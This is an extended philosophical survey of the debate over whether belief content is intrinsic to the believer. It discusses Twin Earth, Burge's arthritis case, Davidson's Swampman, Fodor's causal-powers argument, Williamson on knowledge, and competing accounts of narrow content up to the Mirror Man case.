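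Burge concedes that a person who only partly understands a notion will have some other content that roughly captures his understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this removes most of the motive for saying that the patient also has a belief about arthritis. But the patient may believe both that he has arthritis in his thigh and that he has some painful condition there of the kind he has in his wrists. A better objection is that Burge never says how much a person must understand to have a belief about arthritis, when someone who thought arthritis was a species of bird would surely understand too little.

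Davidson, though an externalist, sides with Burge's critics here. He once thought arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits. If he and his better-informed friend Arthur had both said "Carl has arthritis", someone relaying this to a doctor trying to make a diagnosis could not safely say only that both men believed Carl had arthritis. The person would have to add that Davidson thought calcium was always the cause. Davidson concludes that the simple report would not be quite accurate, because the content of one belief depends on the content of many others. Burge could answer that the report would be accurate but misleading. Neither side has a decisive argument, and the arthritis case depends more than Twin Earth does on how strictly we take everyday reports of what people believe.

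### Swampman

Davidson preferred a different story, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. No one can tell the difference, but Davidson denies that Swampman has any thoughts or means anything by the sounds he makes.

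1. When Swampman comes into existence, he is intrinsically just as Davidson was when the lightning struck.
2. Davidson had many beliefs at that moment.
3. Swampman has none, because nothing has yet happened to him that could connect his inner states with things in the world.
4. So two beings can be exactly alike intrinsically although one has beliefs and the other has none.

The surroundings and the community are the same in this case, and the only relevant difference is in the past. The conclusion is also more extreme than in the other cases, because Twin Oscar has different beliefs from Oscar, whereas Swampman has none. Davidson allowed that an artificial or accidental creature could have beliefs. He wrote that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right sort of history.

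Davidson says that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends or remember his house. This is hard to deny, because nobody can recognise or remember what they have never encountered. Similarly, a person can know that it is raining only if it is raining. Internalists can accept all this, so it does not help Davidson much. Remembering and knowing plainly depend on the world or the past, but belief does not obviously do so. An internalist will say that Swampman *believes* he has lived in that house for years, and is mistaken.

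To rule this out, Davidson needs his general view of how thoughts come to be about things. If only sightings of the moon cause someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon", and the thought it expresses is probably that the moon is there. People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson maintains that all thought must ultimately rest on direct historical connections like this, because otherwise nobody could work out what anyone else thinks or means. He says this argument needs no science fiction, so Swampman only illustrates the theory.

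The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the requirement holds for every thought. Some thoughts may get their content from their role in reasoning, and Swampman could have those straight away. The belief that something exists is a good candidate. If a person holds that belief, it is hard to imagine a duplicate of them who doesn't, whatever the duplicate's history or neighbours. Of all the cases, Swampman would count most heavily against internalism if its central premise were true, but that premise is also the easiest to doubt.

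### What follows if a case works

Professional philosophers lean towards externalism but are divided. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in 2020, 58% of the 1,514 respondents to a question about mental content accepted or leaned towards externalism, 26% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 24% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) The 2009 figures were 51%, 20% and 29%, but the two surveys covered different populations, so we cannot infer that opinion has shifted.

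A majority of this kind is not strong evidence, because it depends heavily on how people react to imaginary cases. In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that most of the East Asian participants in one of their studies did not share the usual reaction among philosophers to a related example about proper names. Noam Chomsky has argued that reactions to cases like Twin Earth reveal how people ordinarily talk about thoughts, and that a science of the mind may not need that way of talking.

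If at least one of the cases works, though, a person's intrinsic properties do not always fix what the person believes, and the identity reading of the requirement is false. It would not follow that *every* belief depends on the believer's surroundings, since Oscar and Twin Oscar might still share all their beliefs about logic.

It also wouldn't follow that beliefs are located outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Putnam's slogan overstates his result. Oscar's surroundings help determine *which* belief he has but, as with Davidson's sunburn, they don't change where the belief is located. Its vehicle could still be a pattern in his brain.

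Even the conclusion that the state of believing depends on the surroundings requires a further assumption. Marian David's *Content Essentialism* (2002) identifies it as the thesis that mental states have their contents essentially, meaning that a state with a different content would have been a different state. Without that thesis, Oscar's surroundings might affect only the content of his state, not which state he is in. Burge accepts a version of the thesis for individual thoughts and uses it to argue that the patient's thought cannot be identical with any of the physical events in his brain. If the patient had lived in the other community, those events would have been the same, but his thought would have been a different one.

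Davidson agrees that thoughts with different contents must be different thoughts, but he rejects Burge's conclusion that thoughts are not physical events in the thinker's body. Two physically identical people still have different pasts, and the events inside one are separate from the events inside the other. An event in one can be a thought about water and an event in the other a thought about XYZ, so each thought can still be a physical event in the body, as Davidson holds. Even if Burge is right, he has not shown that thoughts happen outside the body.

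The duplicates also have a great deal in common. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same brain structure and the same inner speech, and each reaches for a glass when he is thirsty. The arthritis patient has the same pains and dispositions in both situations. Putnam and Burge had to include these similarities to make the people duplicates, and their examples leave open whether some of them are part of believing. The component reading is therefore still tenable if some of what the duplicates share is psychological, and the basis reading is tenable in any case, since the believer's own condition still helps to explain the belief.

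## Must a belief be intrinsic to explain behaviour?

Oscar is thirsty, believes there is water in the jug, and reaches for it. On his own planet, Twin Oscar reaches for a jug of XYZ with the same movement. If the two men's beliefs differ in content, the difference seems to have no effect on what either does. This is awkward for externalists, because we normally explain people's actions by citing what they believe.

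Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who hoped that the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires could become a science, built an influential argument on this point in 1987. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their contents.
2. A thing's causal powers, meaning its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so duplicates share them.
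3. The ordinary contents of beliefs are not intrinsic, since duplicates can differ in them.
4. So beliefs must also have contents of another kind, which duplicates share and which do the causing.

Contents that can differ between duplicates are *wide*, and those that duplicates must share are *narrow*. Fodor defended a version of the component reading of the requirement, on which part of believing is intrinsic and psychological. He was not defending the identity reading, because he accepted the lesson of Twin Earth that belief contents can be wide.

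Premise 1 is close to common sense. Sydney walks to the fridge because of *what* she believes, and if she had believed the beer was in the garage, she would have gone there instead. The cases about duplicates seem to establish premise 3. Most of the dispute has been about premise 2.

### Why causal powers might be intrinsic

One reason for accepting premise 2 is that causation is local. When one billiard ball hits another, the effect depends on the balls' masses and speeds at that moment, not on who made them. McGinn holds that the same is true of brains, and that what happens when a cause acts is always "local, proximate and intrinsic". The chemistry of a lake can influence Oscar's arm only by first changing something in Oscar. Fodor imagined someone tossing a coin on the other side of the world. If it lands heads, every particle in your body acquires the property of being in a universe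 where that coin landed heads, but no particle behaves differently as a result.

The other reason is that we have to compare people's powers in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a 100-kilogram weight that you cannot lift on Earth, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger than you. Oscar can get water by turning on a tap and Twin Oscar cannot. If the two men changed places, though, each would get what the other gets now, so by this test their powers are the same.

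Stephen Stich turned these thoughts into a rule for psychology, the principle of autonomy. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, quotes him as saying that psychologists should concern themselves only with what supervenes on "the current, internal, physical state of the organism". They should ignore anything an exact replica of a person would not share, including the person's history, except for the traces it has left in them. Stich drew a more radical conclusion than Fodor, that if ordinary beliefs are not autonomous in this sense, a scientific psychology might have to do without them. So someone who accepts premise 2 need not conclude that beliefs have intrinsic content, because perhaps a science of behaviour should not mention beliefs.

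### Powers that depend on the surroundings

Some powers do not seem intrinsic. Jennifer McKitrick, who argued in 2003 that there are extrinsic dispositions, gave the example of a key that can open a particular door. If Anna changes the lock on her front door, her old key loses the power to open it, although the key itself has not changed. Park, in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, disputes McKitrick's definition and her examples, and several other philosophers, including David Lewis, have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. They can say that Anna's key still has the power to open any lock of a certain shape, and that she has merely removed such a lock from her door. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis notes that two things can each be disposed to produce a result jointly with the other. On this view, the key and the lock open the door together, and the key's contribution is intrinsic.

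Both descriptions of the key seem correct, and which is more useful depends on what we want to explain. A locksmith copying the key needs to know only its shape, but someone trying to get inside needs to know which door it opens. Similarly, Oscar has the power to get water from his tap and also the power to get whatever liquid is in the pipes. Fodor needs a reason why psychologists should study only the second power.

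Burge agrees that causation is local, but denies that we must therefore classify causes by their local features. An organ might be physically just like a heart but have the function, in the species that has it, of pumping waste. Even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other, it would be reasonable to count them as different kinds of organ, because we usually identify a thing's powers relative to its normal environment.

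Wilson finds an ambiguity in Fodor's argument. Fodor claims that sciences group things by their causal powers and that these powers depend only on a thing's physical make-up. If "causal powers" means only what a thing can do because of its make-up, the first claim is false. Epidemiologists group viral diseases together because viruses cause them, though the diseases have varied effects. Two organisms could match molecule for molecule and still belong to different species because they belonged to separate populations with separate ancestries. If we broaden "causal powers" to include such histories and relations, the first claim may be true, but then physical duplicates need not share their causal powers.

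Fodor's supporters can reply that such groupings are provisional. Many survivors of the Hiroshima bombing developed cancer, but damage to a particular survivor's cells explains that person's cancer, and anyone with the same damage would be ill in the same way. Physicists similarly moved from weight to mass. Wilson accepts these examples but denies that they are typical. Biologists explain why some species died out when the climate suddenly changed by saying that they were too specialised, and specialisation depends on how animals are related to their surroundings. Wilson's examples show that a science can classify by relations and remain a science, so Stich's rule does not follow just from the aim of making psychology scientific. They are weaker evidence that the relations themselves cause anything, which Wilson treats as a separate question.

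Burge also appealed to David Marr's psychological theory of how the visual system works out the shapes of things from the light that reaches the eye. According to Burge, Marr identifies what a visual state represents partly by what normally causes it. Suppose that shadows of a certain size normally cause some visual state in us, and that in a duplicate's world small cracks normally cause the same state. Burge would say that our state represents shadows and the duplicate's represents cracks. Segal replied that the theory gives both states the same, more general content, which covers both shadows and cracks. Frances Egan argued that Marr's theory fundamentally sorts visual states by the mathematical functions they compute rather than by what they represent. These disagreements concern how to interpret Marr, and no experiment on vision seems likely to settle them.

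### Fodor's repair and retreat

Fodor accepted that relations can affect causal powers. Being a planet is relational, since a planet has to orbit something, but he pointed out that whether a thing is a planet affects its path and therefore what it can collide with. He needed a test that would count being a planet as causally relevant but exclude the property of being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads.

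In 1991 Fodor proposed that, roughly, an extrinsic property is causally irrelevant to any outcome with which it is logically connected. Because Anna has a brother, for example, any son she has will be that brother's nephew. Having a brother doesn't give her the power to produce a special kind of boy, since the result follows from what "nephew" means. Fodor thought wide content was like this. Oscar's thoughts about water lead to attempts to get water, and Twin Oscar's thoughts about XYZ lead to attempts to get XYZ, but this difference in results follows from what we mean by calling the attempts different.

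*Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) objects that Fodor applied his test inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation of it gives the results he claimed. The test may also exclude too much. If a man wants to drink and believes he can do so by lifting the glass, those states are conceptually connected to his lifting the glass in order to drink. This seems just as true when we describe his belief in terms of narrow content.

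By the mid-1990s, Fodor no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, think he came to underrate its attractions. But his original argument had a gap that is easy to miss in the debate over premise 2. Because causation is local, something inside Oscar must move his arm, but it doesn't follow that this thing must have a content of its own.

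A vending machine accepts a pound coin because of the coin's size, weight and metal. Being a genuine pound is not intrinsic to the coin, since a perfect forgery would lack that property. The machine would accept the forgery too, because the physical features are what work it, so we need not suppose that coins have a second, intrinsic kind of monetary value. In the same way, the pattern in Oscar's brain that carries his belief might cause his behaviour even if the belief's only content is wide. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, describe a view of this sort, on which a belief has its effects only derivatively, through a mental representation in the head.

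This would be enough for the basis reading of the requirement. To reach the component reading, Fodor has to take premise 1 in a strong sense, so that the content itself makes a difference to behaviour, and not just the vehicle that carries it. If we reject the strong sense and say that only the vehicle matters, it becomes hard to say why *what* Sydney believes should explain where she walks, and Fodor wanted psychology to preserve that kind of explanation.

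### Can the behaviour of duplicates differ?

Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, defends the internalist position without relying on claims about how sciences classify things. She proposes something like a controlled experiment, in which we keep a person's intrinsic properties fixed, vary their relations to the world, and see whether their behaviour changes. In the famous thought experiments it does not. Twin Oscar drinks when Oscar drinks, the arthritis patient goes to the doctor in both situations, and Swampman goes home to Davidson's house.

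Christopher Peacocke objects that Oscar and his twin do behave differently, because Oscar drinks water while his twin drinks XYZ. Gaukroger replies that this difference is due to where the men are, since Oscar would drink XYZ if we secretly switched them.

Burge had devised a case to meet this reply. Both men are on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of H2O and XYZ. Chloe, who is serving drinks, knows which planet each man comes from. When they ask for "water", she brings H2O to Oscar and XYZ to Twin Oscar. The men are in the same surroundings and make the same sounds, but the effects are different. Gaukroger answers that the men's situations do differ, because Chloe has different beliefs about them. If they swapped seats without Chloe noticing, each would get the other's drink. Gaukroger adds that Chloe might be prejudiced against people from Twin Earth and punch Twin Oscar when he asked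 for a drink. It would be absurd to conclude that thoughts about XYZ have the power to get the thinker punched.

Indexical thoughts are harder for Gaukroger. In an example from Gareth Evans, two men with matching inner states each think "my cat is in this room", and they search different rooms. We can't put them in the same room without changing what their thoughts are about, so she admits that her test doesn't apply here. She thinks this matters little, since externalists mostly rely on a person's history, which a sudden switch doesn't change. Fred Adams objected that an intentional action includes the intention behind it, so Oscar and his twin act differently whenever their intentions differ. Gaukroger replies that this assumes intentions have wide contents, when the experiment was meant to investigate the contents of mental states.

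These answers are mostly convincing, but the experiment tests less than it appears to. Two duplicates in the same circumstances will move in the same way if the laws of nature are deterministic, and Gaukroger herself says that their behaviour "cannot" differ. The remaining dispute is over whether the same movements count as the same behaviour, and she allows that the answer may vary with our purposes.

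She therefore adds an argument about prediction. If we know that Twin Oscar grew up with XYZ but not that he is now on Earth, we will wrongly predict that he is about to drink XYZ. Anyone who knows his intrinsic properties and his present surroundings will do better. This is true, but nobody has a full description of another person's intrinsic properties. We predict what people will do from much rougher facts, and some of the useful ones may be partly about the world outside the person.

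### Knowledge and the persistent burglar

Timothy Williamson argues that what a person knows is a fact of this kind. Philosophers call knowing and remembering *factive* because a person can know or remember only what is true. Most philosophers have regarded knowing as a mixture of a mental part, the belief, and a non-mental part, its truth. Stich wrote that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant."

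In *A State of Mind* (2000), Williamson claims that knowing is as purely mental a state as believing or hoping. If he is right, a mental state can fail to be intrinsic for reasons unrelated to its content. Two duplicates in different possible worlds might believe the same thing about how many planets there are, but if only one of them is right, only that one could know it.

Williamson argues that we learn what "mental" means from examples, and that without a theory to protect we would count remembering as mental as readily as imagining. One objection is that people can always tell what mental state they are in, but cannot always tell whether they know something. For example, a citizen who has not yet heard of Lincoln's assassination cannot tell that he no longer knows who is President. Williamson replies that people can be wrong about uncontroversial mental states too. Someone may sincerely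 think that he does not care who wins a match, until he is disappointed by the result and realizes that he had been hoping for a different one.

Williamson also has to show that knowledge can explain what people do. In his best-known example, which Logins quotes in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, a burglar ransacks a house all night at the risk of discovery. Williamson suggests that the burglar stayed so long because he knew, when he went in, that there was a diamond in the house. A true belief that fell short of knowledge would not explain this as well, because it would have made him less likely to search all night. Suppose he believed there was a diamond in the house because someone had told him it was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer. His belief would have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

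Internalists answer that the two burglars are not duplicates, because one of them believes that the diamond is under the bed and the other does not. Gaukroger takes this point from Bernard Molyneux, who also describes a case in which only the outside world varies. Someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar can't know that it is in the house, because it isn't, but he searches all night anyway. Logins replies that knowledge can explain many long searches without explaining every one. That is true, but the search with the diamond missing is the same as the search with it there until someone finds it, and whatever keeps the burglar going in the first case presumably keeps him going in the second.

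Magnus and Cohen suggest that what matters is whether a belief will survive scrutiny. Logins doubts that we can spell this out without either describing mere stubbornness or reintroducing knowledge under another name. McGlynn's (2008) variation on the burglar case helps the internalist. His burglar has a confident, true belief that rests on no false premise but could easily have been false, perhaps because the owner nearly took the diamond to the bank that morning. On Williamson's own account of knowledge, this burglar does not know that the diamond is there, yet it is hard to see why he would stop searching any sooner than a burglar who does know.

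Kipper offers a simpler explanation, that the burglar kept believing there was a diamond in the house. He concedes that Williamson's explanation is better if we may mention only facts from before the search. Logins objects that a state which accompanies an action need not cause it, just as digesting lunch does not cause an afternoon walk. But a belief that the burglar still has at midnight is surely part of what makes him open the next drawer. The internalists seem to have the stronger case about what produces the search. Williamson may still be right that knowledge is often the most useful thing to mention when we predict such a search.

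Williamson also has an argument that bears directly on the component reading. Suppose that tigers live in the mountains and "schmigers", which look just like them, live in the jungle. A traveller has seen both but remembers only the animals in the mountains, and she believes that tigers growl. In a second case, the animals have changed places and she remembers only the ones in the jungle, so she again believes that tigers growl. In a third case, she has her inner state from the first case and the surroundings from the second. She remembers the animals in the mountains, but these were schmigers, so she believes that schmigers growl and has no belief about tigers. Williamson concludes that believing that tigers growl is not just a matter of satisfying one inner condition and one outer condition. If it were, she would also have that belief in the third case, since she would satisfy both conditions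 there.

Magnus and Cohen reply that the outer condition must concern the particular representation in the traveller's head and which animals it came from. A belief can therefore have an inner and an outer part even though we cannot freely combine parts from different cases. Weight shows that they are right. An object weighs 100 newtons if its mass is 10 kilograms and the strength of gravity is 10 newtons per kilogram, or if its mass is 20 kilograms and the strength is 5. With a mass of 10 kilograms and a strength of 5, it weighs only 50. Williamson's reasoning would apply here too, but mass is still intrinsic to the object and partly determines its weight.

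## Is there a kind of content that duplicates always share?

If belief resembles weight, something about the believer should correspond to mass, and several philosophers have tried to say what. Kim suggested that if a state explains an action but depends on the surroundings, it contains an internal core that could explain the action instead. Stich described ordinary beliefs as hybrids of an intrinsic component and facts about the believer's history and setting. John Perry separated a person's belief *state*, which the person's intrinsic properties determine, from its *object*, which is what the person believes.

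On the component reading, this core must be psychological, so many internalists look for narrow content, a way of representing the world that Oscar and Twin Oscar share.

### Belief states and their objects

Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, develops Perry's distinction. He defines a person's belief state as the facts solely about that person that help determine what he or she believes. On this definition, a belief state must be intrinsic.

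Brown argues that states and objects of belief do not match one to one. Burge's arthritis patient is in the same state in both communities but believes different things. People in different states can also believe the same thing, as Brown shows with Pierre, a character Saul Kripke invented in 1979. Pierre grows up in France, hears about London, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London and learns English from his neighbours, without discovering that the city he lives in is the one he calls "Londres". If he lives in a lovely part of town, he will also come to say "London is pretty", and he will then believe the same thing by being in two different states. Either state alone would have given him the belief.

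This makes it harder to find the core of a belief. The ordinary report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" shows only that he is in one of the many states that would give him that belief, so we cannot identify his state by removing London from it.

Brown nevertheless thinks that belief states have contents of their own. He calls these contents *immediate objects* and defines them as whatever a person would believe in any situation where they were in the same state. The arthritis patient, for example, believes in both communities that he has the disease called "arthritis" in his thigh. Because his neighbours use the word differently, in one community this immediate belief makes it true that he believes he has arthritis, and in the other that he believes he has tharthritis. Perception can make a similar difference. If Corina stares at a stranger and thinks that the person she is looking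 at is a spy, and the stranger is Fred, she believes of Fred that he is a spy.

Brown admits that his definition does not guarantee that there are any immediate objects. One of his reasons for expecting them comes from Daniel Dennett. A person's state makes the person better suited to some possible worlds than to others, so we could treat the worlds the person is best suited to as the state's content. Brown later set out some objections to this idea in an article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A baby that jerks its hand away from a hot stove is well suited to worlds where heat damages skin, but it need not believe that heat damages skin. Someone who believes that a murderer is after them would do best in a world with no murderer.

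Brown also argues that it is hard to see how an intrinsic state without content could combine with a person's surroundings to determine what they believe. But in his own comparison with weight, mass helps to determine weight without being a kind of weight, so an intrinsic state might help to determine a content without having one. His remaining reason, which concerns rationality, is stronger.

### Why expect a shared content?

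Fodor meant his argument from causation to show that there must be narrow contents. Other arguments appeal to what it is reasonable for a person to believe, what people can know about their own thoughts, and what it is like to be conscious.

In Kripke's original story, Pierre lives in an ugly part of London. He says "London is not pretty" but still says "Londres est jolie". If we report both beliefs in the ordinary way, he believes that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, which is a contradiction. Yet he has not reasoned badly, and he could not discover the mistake just by thinking, because he lacks a fact about geography. A natural response is that his two beliefs have different narrow contents, which do not contradict each other, and that we should judge his rationality by these contents.

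This is a good argument for a kind of content that reflects how things seem to Pierre, but a weaker one for *narrow* content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stalnaker's reply that we do need to distinguish the world according to Pierre from what our sentences about him express, but that the world according to Pierre may depend just as much on his surroundings and community. One of his ways of thinking about London came from talk he heard in France, and the other from living in London. The two are different, but it does not follow that every duplicate of Pierre would share them.

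The argument from self-knowledge relies on a case called *slow switching*. Suppose Oscar moves to Twin Earth without realising it. At first his "water" thoughts are still about H2O. After many years of using XYZ, they seem to become thoughts about XYZ, but Oscar notices no change. If people can tell by introspection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, the content they introspect cannot be wide.

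Burge denies that knowing what one is thinking includes being able to tell whether two thoughts have the same content. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking about water", he uses the same concept in the report as in the thought it reports, so the report is right whichever liquid he is thinking about. Critics reply that to know he is thinking about water, Oscar must be able to rule out that he is thinking about XYZ, which is a real possibility for someone who has been switched. This objection may be a problem for externalism, but it does not establish narrow content without the claim that introspection can compare contents. It is far from obvious that a person can tell by introspection whether a thought from twenty years ago had exactly the same content as one today.

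Consciousness provides a more direct argument. The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as the way a ripe tomato looks. Brian Loar, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and others have defended *phenomenal intentionality*, the view that some content comes from phenomenal character alone. Put simply, Horgan and Tienson's argument for narrow content is:

1. Some mental content depends only on phenomenal character.
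2. Phenomenal character depends only on what is going on inside the person.
3. So some mental content depends only on what is going on inside the person.

Defenders of the premises imagine aliens who build an exact copy of your brain and connect it to a computer that keeps it working just as yours does. Many people find it plausible that the copy would have experiences like yours, and that the world would therefore seem a certain way to it. Both premises are controversial. Some externalists hold that even phenomenal character depends partly on the surroundings, and many philosophers have thought that the feel of an experience is independent of its content.

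The argument is most convincing for perception. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, is sympathetic to a version that concerns only how a perceiver's surroundings appear. Belief is harder, because there is nothing it is like for a sleeping person to believe that snails are hermaphrodites. Defenders of the argument must either restrict it to occurrent thoughts or show how standing beliefs get their content from conscious states. Loar tried to base the content of concepts on perceptual experience. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, argues that this cannot account for conceptual thought, and that internalists should accept that thinking has its own phenomenal character. It is much more doubtful that thinking has such a character than that perception does.

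Pitt also objects to Loar's compromise, which gives a belief both a wide "social" content and a narrow "psychological" one. In Pitt's example, Paul thinks that some of the animals people call cats are really giant salamanders that mimic cats, and he suspects that his neighbour owns one. He sees the animal in the garden and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt Lydia overhears and reports that Paul believes there is a cat in the garden. On Loar's view, Paul's belief then has the social content that a feline mammal is there and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there. Nothing can be both a mammal and an amphibian, so Pitt finds it implausible that one belief has both contents.

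Loar could answer that we use one content to report Paul's belief to others and the other to explain his reasoning. But suppose the animal is an ordinary cat. Then the social content is true and the psychological content is false, so it is unclear whether Paul's belief is true. Internalists who accept two contents need to say which one determines whether a belief is true.

### Descriptions and roles in reasoning

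Oscar and Twin Oscar both think of "water" as the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. Perhaps this description is the narrow content of their concept. On Earth it picks out H2O, and on Twin Earth it picks out XYZ.

The words in the description may have wide contents too. "Liquid" has a technical meaning that need not match what liquids look like. We can imagine a Twin Earth where people apply the word to very fine powders, and similar stories might work for "sky" and "lake". We could replace each of these words with a further description, but the words in that description may raise the same problem. If Burge is right that his argument extends to sofas, contracts and colours, there may not be enough words without wide contents to complete the description.

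Ned Block, in 1986, developed an approach that does not require us to put the content into words. On his view, a state's narrow content depends on its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in reasoning and decision-making between perception and action. It works best for logical words. Suppose that Kai's brain uses a symbol, which we can write as #, in the following ways:

- If Kai believes P and believes Q, Kai is likely to come to believe P # Q.
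- If Kai believes P # Q, Kai is likely to come to believe P.
- If Kai believes P # Q, Kai is likely to come to believe Q.

We can reasonably conclude that # means "and", because these rules closely match the ones logicians use for "and". Nothing outside Kai seems to affect what # means. A duplicate of Kai on any planet would have a symbol with the same role.

"Water" is less like this. Its role includes the inferences Oscar makes from rain to puddles and from thirst to the tap, and it changes whenever he learns something about water. If all these inferences fix the content, then finding out that water expands when it freezes changes the content of all his beliefs about water. We normally distinguish learning something new about water from coming to mean something new by "water", and it is hard to see how to do that here. A more serious problem is that we cannot tell from a belief's role in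 reasoning what would make it true. Block himself asked, "is narrow content really content?", and left the question open.

Even if a conceptual role isn't a kind of content, it may still be psychological. It concerns how a person reasons and decides, which is more than a fact about brain tissue.

### From environments to contents

Stephen White (1982) and Fodor (1987) proposed that a narrow content is a *function*, a rule that takes an environment as input and gives a wide content as output. Similarly, the instruction "take the second left" leads to different streets depending on where you start. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same rule in their heads, but they acquired it in different places. The relevant environment is the one in which a person acquired the concept, not the one the person is in now.

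Both men express a belief by saying "water is wet". The rule gives that belief the content that H2O is wet on Earth and that XYZ is wet on Twin Earth. The rule itself is neither true nor false, just as "take the second left" does not lead anywhere until you choose a starting point. This is the worst problem for the proposal, because we naturally expect a content to represent the world as being some way. Fodor also pointed out that we cannot express such a narrow content in English, since the English words we would use have wide contents.

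One way to get a content that is true or false is to use the environment twice, first to determine which wide content the belief would have there, and then to determine whether that content would be true there. Stalnaker called the result a *diagonal proposition*, though he introduced the idea for another purpose. But this method applies only to environments that contain the belief. It gives no answer for a world without thinkers, where the thought that someone is thinking ought to be false. We also have to decide what counts as the same belief in another environment. Requiring only the same pattern in the brain isn't enough, because the same pattern might mean "dogs have fur" there, and requiring the same narrow content assumes what we wanted to explain.

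David Chalmers avoids these difficulties by starting from what a thinker could work out by reason alone. He defines a *scenario* as a complete, detailed way things might be, for all one can tell without appealing to experience. A scenario also specifies who you are in it and what time it is. To find a thought's narrow content, we suppose, for each scenario, that things actually are that way, and ask whether we should then accept the thought. The narrow content is the set of scenarios for which the answer is yes.

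We can compare the two accounts by applying them to "water is wet":

| Suppose the lakes and taps around you contain… | Wide content given by White and Fodor's rule | Is this scenario in Chalmers's set? |
|---|---|---|
| H2O, which is wet | That H2O is wet | Yes |
| XYZ, which is wet | That XYZ is wet | Yes |
| A fine dry powder that only feels wet | That the powder is wet | No |

White and Fodor's rule gives a different content in each row. Chalmers's set is the same for both men and still excludes some ways the world might be, so it amounts to a shared claim about the world.

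The method depends on treating each scenario as *actual*. If the liquid in our lakes turns out to be XYZ, then water is XYZ, and it is still wet. We could ask instead what would have been the case if XYZ had filled the lakes rather than H2O. Putnam answers that the lakes would not have contained water. The narrow content of the thought "water is H2O" includes the first scenario but excludes the second. The account also handles the case of Pierre, since both his beliefs are true in scenarios where the pretty city he heard about in France and the ugly one he lives in are different places.

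To apply the method, we need a description of each scenario that does not use words like "water". Chalmers allows only "semantically neutral" terms, roughly those for which nobody could construct a Twin Earth story, plus words such as "I" and "now". A scenario belongs to a thought's narrow content if we could infer the thought from the scenario's description by reasoning alone. It is doubtful that there are enough neutral terms to describe a whole world, so the method faces a new form of the main problem for descriptions. It is also unclear how to apply the method to dogs and other animals that seem to have beliefs but do not reason about how things might turn out to be.

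### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Speaks*, say that Chalmers's programme is widely regarded as the best hope for narrow content. Their book *Narrow Content* (2018) is the most sustained argument against narrow content.

*Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, 2020) summarises the precise definition on which the book's argument depends. A *content assignment* gives a content to every possible thought, where a thought is a particular state or event in a particular person. Each thought also has a profile, which covers its intrinsic properties and its relations to the rest of the person's inner life. Byrne compares this to a brick's position in a house. If two houses are exactly alike, the top left brick of one porch corresponds to the top left brick of the other. An assignment is *narrow* if thoughts with the same profile always receive the same content.

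We could easily invent a narrow assignment by giving every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4, so the interesting question is whether any narrow assignment is useful. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suggest that a thought's content should at least determine whether the thought is true, given the circumstances in which it occurs.

They then ask which circumstances we have to include. The possible world is not enough, because two duplicates in one world can think "I am in room 250" and only one of them be right. We can allow for this by adding the person. But imagine Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself exactly, over and over, while the world around her changes. A thought that is true in one cycle may be false in the next, so we must add the time as well. World, person and time are just what Chalmers's scenarios specify. Mirror Man is meant to show that these are still not enough:

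1. Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical, so every thought he has in one half of his brain has a mirror image in the other.
2. On one side he sees the philosopher Kit Fine, and on the other a perfect wax copy of Fine. With each half of his brain, he thinks "That is human".
3. The two thoughts have the same profile, so a narrow assignment must give them the same content.
4. They occur in the same world, in the same person and at the same time, so if nothing else matters, they must both be true or both be false.
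5. But the thought about Fine is true, and the thought about the wax copy is false.

An internalist could add more circumstances, such as the place where the thought occurs, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne construct further cases to defeat these additions. The only safe addition seems to be the thought itself, so that the same content can be true for one thought and false for another. They reply that this makes the requirement far too easy to satisfy. We could give every thought the same content, true for a thought whenever that thought is true, but we would learn nothing from it about what anyone believes.

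The case also weakens the argument from rationality. Mirror Man can safely reason from his left-hand thought to itself, but not to his right-hand one, because the two thoughts concern different things. Both thoughts have the same narrow content, so narrow content cannot explain why only the first inference is safe. It seemed useful for telling Pierre's two ideas of London apart only because those ideas do not match perfectly.

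### Replies to the attack

Some internalists doubt that Mirror Man is possible as described. Hattiangadi (2019), in *In Defence of Narrow Content*, calls the argument a powerful challenge to some of the most influential forms of internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answers that the two halves of his brain are in effect two agents. If so, the case is another version of room 250. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, asks why we should count Mirror Man as one person and not as conjoined twins.

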